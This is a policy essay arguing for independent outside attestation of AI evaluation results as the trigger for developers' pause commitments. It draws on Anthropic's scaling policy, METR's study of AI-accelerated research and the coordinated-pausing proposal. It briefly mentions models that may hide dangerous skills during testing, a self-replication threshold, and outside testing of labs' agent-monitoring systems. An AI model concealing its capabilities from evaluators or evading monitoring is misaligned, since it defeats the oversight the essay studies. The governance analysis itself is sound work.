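# Independent attestation of AI evaluation results as a trigger for developers' advance commitments

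## How an outside signature can trigger a developer's promise

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises about what they will do if a system turns out to be dangerous, such as adding safeguards, holding back a release or stopping training. The company that made the promise almost always decides when it must act on it. Independent attestation would give that decision to an outsider. The developer and the outsider would agree beforehand on a test and on the result that triggers the promise, and the outsider would sign a statement if the test produced that result. The signature would make the promised action due, whatever the developer thought of the result.

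The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes evaluations as standardised tests of how an AI system performs on specific tasks, from multiple-choice questions to simulated office work. Some test for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. A capability threshold is the level of performance at which a developer has promised to behave differently.

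In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky calls such promises "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay if it doesn't. In his worked example, the tripwire is the ability to coach someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Nobody can run the real experiment, so evaluators use easier tests instead, and Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when those tests show the tripwire is near. Part of the appeal of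 such commitments is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

A promise triggered by an outside signature is one kind of conditional commitment, a promise made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents based largely on conditional commitments. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until its safeguards meet a matching standard, and Meta's to stop development at its own critical level. The commitment in their list that comes closest to requiring a signature is Nvidia's, under which models with its highest risk score need approval from an "independent committee", for example Nvidia's own AI ethics committee. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking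 a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and no standardised external audits.

Lawmakers have also mostly let developers assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the law offers a choice.

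### The developer as judge of its own promise

A developer that sets the threshold, runs the test and reads the result can always conclude, without being dishonest, that its promise is not yet due. Anthropic (2026), reviewing in February two and a half years of its own if-then commitments, called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards anyway. A company that had to install a more expensive safeguard could look at the same evidence and decide to wait.

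The best-documented case is also Anthropic's. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the improvement. In the policy's example, an ordinary year makes models effectively 9 times larger (3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency), so a year at double the rate makes them 81 times larger (9 × 9). Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met (the policy's wording is "if we determine").

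In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit evaluator that read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

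On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three successive versions of the filing and found no separate announcement. The company was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic relied on forecasts to declare that it had crossed its threshold, rather than waiting for a settled measurement. But the company chose the date and the grounds, and METR's opinion, though informed, did not oblige it to act. The threshold commits Anthropic to a list of security and monitoring projects, but not to a halt. Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

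### What goes into an attested trigger

An attestation is a signed statement by an independent party, the attester, that a condition has or has not come true. (In computer security, "attester" can instead mean the device being inspected.) METR had data, access and a view, but it lacked signing authority, which is the agreed right to issue the attestation that the developer's promised action depends on.

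*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* distinguishes tests, which generate evidence about what a model does, from attestation and audit, which check a claim somebody is already making. An attester can therefore sign based on the developer's own tests, provided it can see how the developer ran them. One way to see this is to work inside the developer. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with "employee-like access". A deal can also name n attesters and require a quorum of k to sign before the attestation counts.

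Besides naming the attester, the parties have to agree on the threshold, the test procedure, the action the developer must take, the deadline, what happens by default if the attester says nothing, and how appeals work. A developer that doesn't want to stop could exploit most of these terms if they were left vague.

The contract needs to define what the threshold measures and how an estimate can meet it. Anthropic first described its threshold, a doubling, as AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a lower bar if twice the research effort yields less than twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) logged the correction in April. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian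 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that the company's benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A promise set at 2 would not be due if the contract uses the best estimate, but it would be due if the contract requires only that the confidence interval include 2. The parties must choose between these rules before they see the estimate.

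The test procedure must specify which models count and how hard the testers try. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). An attester who saw only released products would have signed a lower figure. Effort matters because, as Karnofsky warns, a model that seems harmless in testing may show the dangerous skill under different prompts or with better tools. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

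The action should be something an outsider can check. "Pause," for example, could mean stopping a training run in progress, starting no new ones, or taking a finished model away from the company's own researchers, and these differ enormously in cost. The parties can also put part of the action beyond the developer's control through escrow, in which the developer leaves money, documents or cryptographic keys with a third party who hands them over only on agreed conditions.

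Deadlines matter because testing often runs late. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had expired, then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. That reason is respectable, but a developer that controls the schedule for its own commitment can usually find a respectable reason to extend it. Appeals carry a similar risk. A developer needs some way to contest a botched measurement, but if an appeal suspends the promised action for ninety days, the developer can keep training for that long just by filing one.

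### Stop conditions, release conditions and silence

A stop condition is a trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, that obliges the developer to halt or restrict something. A release condition is a trigger, such as proof that safeguards are adequate, that lets something held back go ahead. OpenAI's "Critical" tier contains both, since OpenAI must halt development when the capability appears and may resume it once safeguards are good enough.

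An attester looks for a capability when checking a stop condition, but tries to refute the developer's case when checking a release condition. The second task resembles the red-teaming that Karnofsky describes, in which a team attacks the safeguards and certifies them only if the attacks fail. Release conditions with no attester already exist. Anthropic put off its next big training run from November 2026 to January 2027 and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*.

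Sometimes the attester will sign nothing because experts disagree or the data arrive late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such studies take long enough for more powerful models to appear before the results do. The contract therefore needs a default for when no attestation arrives by the deadline.

If the aim is caution and nobody has signed either way, the parties should treat the danger in a stop condition as found, so the developer stops, and the safeguards in a release condition as unproven, so the developer waits. A single rule that treats every unsigned condition as unmet is cautious about release but reckless about stopping, because the developer can keep training by withholding data the attester needs.

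The cautious version lets the attester, or anyone able to obstruct the attester, halt a company by doing nothing, and some of those halts will be pointless. A contract can reduce this problem by making the response depend on why the attestation is missing. If the developer withheld data, the stop begins at once. If the attester is merely slow, there is a short extension before any stop, and a substitute attester takes over. Someone who thinks a needless halt does more harm than a late one should prefer a rule that lets the developer continue when the attester is silent on a stop condition.

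### Three labs and one signature

Suppose that three invented developers, Labs A, B and C, promise to stop training larger models if AI has doubled the pace of research at any one of them, and to resume only when an attester has signed that their safeguards are adequate. The idea has relatives in print, among them a 2023 paper on coordinated pausing by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett and Anthropic's June 2026 remarks on a conditional pause. The labs agree on these terms:

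| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Best estimate of a lab's yearly progress in AI capabilities is at least 2.0 times the baseline, mainly because of AI |
| Test procedure | Each quarter every lab hands over scores for all its models, unreleased ones included; the attester reruns a sample |
| Attester | One outside body with evaluators embedded in all three labs |
| Action | Within 7 days, all three labs stop training any model that uses more computing power than their largest existing one |
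| Deadline | For pace, 30 days after the quarter ends; for safeguards, 60 days after the labs submit their evidence |
| Default on silence | Nothing signed on pace: the labs stop. Nothing signed on safeguards: they stay stopped |
| Appeal | A panel rules within 21 days; the stop holds meanwhile |

The first quarter of 2027 ends on 31 March, and the labs hand over their scores a week later. On 26 April the attester signs a statement that Lab B is progressing at 2.1 times the baseline. By 3 May all three labs have stopped their larger runs. Lab B appeals on 5 May, arguing that test questions had leaked into its training data and inflated its scores, and the panel rejects the appeal on 25 May. The labs submit evidence about their safeguards on 1 July. The attester has until 30 August to sign, does so on 20 August, and training resumes the next day. The labs would have had to stop by 7 May even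 if the attester had signed nothing by 30 April, and they would have remained paused if it had signed nothing by 30 August.

That is the deal working. It can fail in four places.

The measurement can be wrong. With an interval as wide as METR's, a measured pace of 2.1 is compatible with a true pace well under 2, in which case three companies would have lost more than three months of training because of measurement error. A true pace of 2.3 could just as easily be measured as 1.9, and then no company would stop training.

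The attester can knowingly sign a false figure. It might know the pace is 2.1 and sign that it is 1.8, perhaps because Lab B pays its fees and will choose next year's attester. Or it might measure 1.8 and sign 2.1 because somebody wants Lab B stopped.

Lab B can accept that the attestation is genuine and still keep training if it calculates that any penalty would be less than the next model is worth.

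A Lab D that never joined can keep training all summer. Anthropic cited this worry as its reason for separating its own plans from its advice to the industry. It argued that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky proposes an escape clause that frees a company from its promise when a rival outside the arrangement comes close to building something more capable. But if Lab B decides when Lab D is close, Lab B regains the discretion it had before, so an outside attester needs to judge that condition too.

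Better tests would reduce the wrong measurements, and reaching Lab D would take wider membership or a law. The other two failures depend on how the parties design the deal, and the proposals differ on two points. The first is who signs: the developer itself, an auditor shared by all the labs, a public authority, or several parties together. The second is what makes Lab B stop on 3 May if it doesn't want to.

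## The view that the developer should keep the decision

One view is that the developer alone should decide whether its promise has come due. Outside evaluators may inspect, test and publish, but they should not sign the attestation. METR's investigation of Anthropic in late 2026 was a fairly hard test of this arrangement.

### Why the developer might judge best

A developer's staff know things that outsiders struggle to learn even when the company invites them in. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In extracts that Mowshowitz published, METR describes the two employees it worked with most closely as probably the best-informed people at Anthropic on this measurement. Even with their help, METR repeatedly changed its view of what might slow progress as it received more detailed information, and it had little confidence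 in its final view. An attester in that position, with a deadline to meet, might have signed a conclusion that it would have reversed a month later.

Written thresholds also fail to fit some cases. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that a model at the level it had first considered would not need those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records both changes. An attester who held the company to the 2023 text would have required safeguards that Anthropic no longer thought necessary.

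The latest change, on 8 July 2026, is harder to interpret. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research had left open the case in which overall AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because whatever was holding progress back might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The reasoning is sensible, but the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold date from 15 July, only a week after the revision. A company that judges its own threshold can also rewrite it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a change clarifies the threshold or weakens it.

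A developer can also act before anyone has finished evaluating a model. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

A developer loses months of work if it stops needlessly and faces lawsuits if it should have stopped and didn't, whereas an attester mostly risks its reputation. That is a reason to let the developer weigh the two errors against each other, but not a very strong one, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe, and the fines are small. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, and it is still unclear what counts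 as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). By comparison, Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power total roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Some of these arguments are also weaker than they seem, because an attested trigger would not prevent a developer from stopping early. Lab B, in the invented example, could still halt in January on a hunch, without anyone's signature. It would lose only the freedom to keep going after the attester had signed, or to resume before the attester was satisfied. So the case for developer discretion depends on how often a developer would be right to continue when an outsider would have stopped it. The 2023 threshold for self-copying models is a plausible example of this, but the delay of the Mythos models is not, because Anthropic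 could have delayed them under any contract.

### What companies have written about stopping

Developers set out their conditional commitments in documents usually called safety frameworks. Stelling and Murray's team at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent, so the low scores can't be due only to an impossible standard.

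Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss stopping, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure their own risk against that of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to loosen its standards together.

Defenders of discretion could reply that the wording is deliberately loose because nobody knows yet what the evidence will look like. But their argument depends on an identifiable person weighing the evidence and answering for the result, and few of the frameworks name such a person. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero (Anthropic got 75 percent), and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they do, and predate Anthropic's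 2026 policy rewrite.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 adds an external auditor as its third layer but leaves the release decision with the developer, since the auditor has no stated power over releases. The auditor could report that a model's safeguards were inadequate, and the developer could still release the model. Anthropic remarked after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later held that comment against the company, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. A developer that believes it must stay ahead has an obvious reason to treat an ambiguous test result as permission to continue.

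### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each capability level had matching safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment.

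Anthropic wants to keep the decision mainly because it worries that careless rivals would set the pace if a careful developer paused alone. It adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that nobody can specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its policy therefore now calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of listing required controls as earlier versions did.

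The policy keeps two narrower promises to delay in an appendix, both about "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic judges whether either condition is met. Neither promise applies when, for example, four companies are level and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for.

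The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision about development and release. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

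Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports must have no financial stake in the company. They see a nearly complete private version of the report. Apart from confidential details, they may publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but they can't block the company's decisions. Their review is compulsory only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions.

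Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the new version as "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred withdrawing them openly to breaking them silently. When Calvin raised the same change in October, Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility. He pointed to choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

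Anthropic's main reason explains why it won't promise to stop alone, but not why it should be the judge. If it promised to stop when rivals stop, an outsider could still certify what the rivals were doing. Anthropic seems to accept this in principle. It writes in the policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, and it defends its own discretion as a stopgap.

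### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outsider with no power to decide may still have influence. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. By August Anthropic had let METR examine the underlying data.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, figures for computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

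METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a benchmark estimate of 1.9, based on an index Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. The estimate's confidence interval omits some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the calculation is set up. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and was 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

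METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's doubts about the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

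In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic removed.

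Whether those conclusions put Anthropic over its own threshold depends on the wording of its policy, which sets the condition as "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling relative to both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. On METR's figures, a doubling is about as likely as not, and the requirement that automation plausibly explain much of it is easy to satisfy. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. That finding gives some support to the requirement that acceleration seem likely to increase further.

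In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought that the threshold "has already been crossed". Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, but she neither worked on the investigation nor saw the unredacted report. She also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so improving them 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner when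 research goes faster. Her figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but she calls it very uncertain, and the polls provide little confirmation.

Zinner reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers closest to the question leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra considered evidence up to October, so the two opinions don't strictly conflict. An attester would have faced a hard decision at either date. That is a reason to prefer judgement to a mechanical rule, but someone other than Anthropic could make the judgement.

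### What Anthropic did next

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second concern is serious, because publishing the evidence could speed up the whole industry, but a signed yes-or-no verdict would reveal very little. If the evidence has to stay secret, the public can get only a verdict, so it matters a good deal who gives it.

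McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Five days later, Anthropic declared in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. It had been revising that filing for two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may be why the declaration appeared there first. If so, liability helped prompt the disclosure, as defenders of developer discretion expect it to. METR may have changed Anthropic's mind, or Anthropic may have been moving towards the declaration anyway. Before METR published, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

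The declaration did not clearly trigger even the review and delays that remain in the policy. Outside review is compulsory for reports that cover a model over the threshold, but Anthropic had based its declaration on models it expected to build. One day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore maintain that it had met the threshold without having a model that required review. The promises to delay can apply to a model that is about to exist, but they also depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

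On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, although its policy did not require the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. IANS reports in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days before letting newly trained models that advance its capabilities help develop more powerful ones.

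The best evidence for leaving the decision with the developer is that Anthropic slowed down on its own, at some loss to itself, without an attester having to prove anything. A month earlier, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had not been willing to do so.

Outsiders cannot check either measure. They do not know whether the training run would have been ready in November, and large technical projects often start late for ordinary reasons. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic decides what counts as small. It also decides which models are advanced enough for the 14-day wait and when the wait begins. The wait is much shorter than the initial 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose.

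Anthropic's closest answer to this objection is its plan to admit embedded evaluators, which McCandlish describes as separate from METR's study. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm when a training run began and whether a model had sat idle for two weeks. Anthropic's own staff are also a check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted risk reports and the policy bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to keep employees from raising safety concerns in public. With that many people able to object, an invented delay would be hard to keep secret.

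It would be much harder to detect whether Anthropic had interpreted the evidence generously in January. Anthropic will end the delay once it is satisfied with its progress, but it has no agreed test for deciding when that is. An embedded evaluator could report when training began but would have no basis for showing that it began too soon.

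## The view that one auditor shared by all developers should sign

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone because it feared that careless rivals would carry on. If one outside auditor signed the evaluation results of all participating labs, and a bad result at any of them made them all stop, none would have to stop alone. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes how this might work.

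### The scheme and its four versions

The scheme has five steps. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the stop, the first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once a safety threshold is reached.

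Besides stopping training, developers would have to restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Members couldn't let the public download their frontier models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result has to be to trigger a stop and how alike two models must be to count as similar. They suggest that the threshold for resuming might be higher than the one for stopping, and expect whoever applies it to need discretion.

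They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | What holds the labs to the stop | Who notifies the other labs | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Nobody in particular; results are public | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties, which the labs police themselves | The lab whose model failed | The labs together |
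| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor, which monitors the labs | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law, with fines | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The weaker versions would probably break down over when labs may resume. Alaga and Schuett expect labs whose models passed to want to restart before the lab whose model failed. Deciding jointly is not much safer, since every lab with a vote loses money while the pause lasts. Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least and think the law should eventually require pauses. They place the mutual auditor close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what might actually happen.

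### What each lab would sign

Under the mutual auditor version, each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, and the labs need no contract with each other. The main clauses are the same for everyone:

1. The auditor may test every frontier model the lab develops. It writes and updates the tests, with input from the labs.
2. If the auditor reports that one of the lab's models has failed, the lab stops the agreed activities.
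3. The auditor may tell the other labs about the failure.
4. If the auditor reports a failure at another lab, this lab stops too.
5. The lab resumes only when the auditor gives permission.

A lab that signs may have to stop even though all its own models have passed, on evidence it never sees.

In the invented example, Labs A, B and C would each hold one of these contracts. When the auditor signs that Lab B has crossed the threshold, Labs A and C stop without speaking to Lab B or seeing its scores. By June, Lab A might point out that its own pace is only 1.5 and ask why it is still waiting. If pausing were voluntary, Lab A could restart, which would give Lab B an excuse to follow. With a shared auditor, all three wait until the auditor signs on 20 August.

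Unlike the 2023 scheme, the example is triggered by a company's pace of research rather than by a dangerous model. The other labs therefore have no failed model to compare theirs with, and the contract has to state directly which training stops. When the trigger is a dangerous model, the labs have to make that comparison, which creates a confidentiality problem. Labs A and C can't identify their similar models unless the notice describes Lab B's model, and Lab B will want to keep the model's size, design and training data secret.

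According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved currently know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. An auditor shared by all developers would need some of that secrecy, but would also have to compare labs and warn competitors. The contracts could make this easier by defining similarity with one number, such as the computing power used in training, so that the notice to competitors needn't reveal anything else.

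### The case for sharing

With one auditor, every developer faces the same tests and thresholds. Anthropic's speed-up looked smaller when METR included other developers' models, and METR could only guess why. An auditor with unreleased scores from every developer would have a better chance of finding out.

Alaga and Schuett also expect an outside auditor to be less biased than a developer testing itself, though they admit that nobody has evidence yet for the benefits of coordinated pausing. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A shared auditor would at least have access to the models, and could use that access to check whether developers had paused.

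All notices would pass through the auditor, so rivals would not have to discuss their plans with each other. This may reduce the antitrust risk. The auditor could also compare the labs' precautions directly. Currently, Anthropic has to judge its rivals' precautions from outside when it decides whether its remaining promises to delay apply.

### How close METR already is

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only one organisation could serve as the mutual auditor. That was ARC Evals, which has since become METR. It is still the nearest thing to one. During 2026 METR tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, attacked both companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It also ran a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating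 frontier AI systems?*

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. These are much better terms than METR had for its eleven-week study. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR was the only one in the top tier at the time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

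OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approved of all four but thought their access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The announced terms at both companies cover access and publication but don't include a power to stop training.

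The American government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is small. In September, the podcast ChinaTalk referred to CAISI's $10 million and to "METR's monopoly on trust." If the $10 million is a yearly budget, METR raised about seven times as much in six months, with donors committing around $71 million by August. Hatheway (2026) adds in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the labs that build them.

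No evaluator appears to have said publicly whether it would accept the power to stop several labs at once. METR came closest in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement it issued because people had begun to call it an auditor. METR wrote that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation and with no formal expectation that its findings would affect release. It was interested in doing third-party evaluations and happy for others to do them, but its priority was the science of evaluation, which didn't require it to be an auditor. METR now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence, which is a different job from deciding when three companies may resume work.

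### What could go wrong with a single signer

A stop could cost developers billions of dollars in revenue, and the decision would rest partly on the auditor's judgement. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers will hand over so much power unless they trust the auditor, find the tests objective enough and see their main competitors join. They think even these conditions might not be enough.

Those companies would have reason to fear false alarms, because one mistake would stop all of them. Suppose the auditor wrongly reports a doubling in 5 percent of its quarterly measurements. With three labs and independent errors, the chance of at least one false stop is 14 percent each quarter (1 − 0.95³) and 46 percent over four quarters (1 − 0.95¹²). A single auditor's errors probably wouldn't be independent, since it would use the same methods at every lab. That makes separate false alarms rarer, but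 a test too weak to reveal a dangerous skill in Lab A's model will probably miss it in the other labs' models too.

An appeal is likely to correct only false alarms. Even a competent auditor could underestimate the pace, and then all three labs would be content and nobody would ask for a second opinion.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's work substantially, and one had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. They changed their minds when they saw the data, but Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that some disagreement remained within the team. METR could describe that disagreement in a long document, but a signed yes or no would have hidden it.

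The labs could also pressure the auditor. A company that loses a lot of money because of a mistaken stop may sue, and METR's $71 million would cover little of such a claim. People harmed by a danger the auditor missed would find it harder to sue, so an auditor worried about its survival would lean towards letting training continue. The contracts could limit its liability, if the labs agreed.

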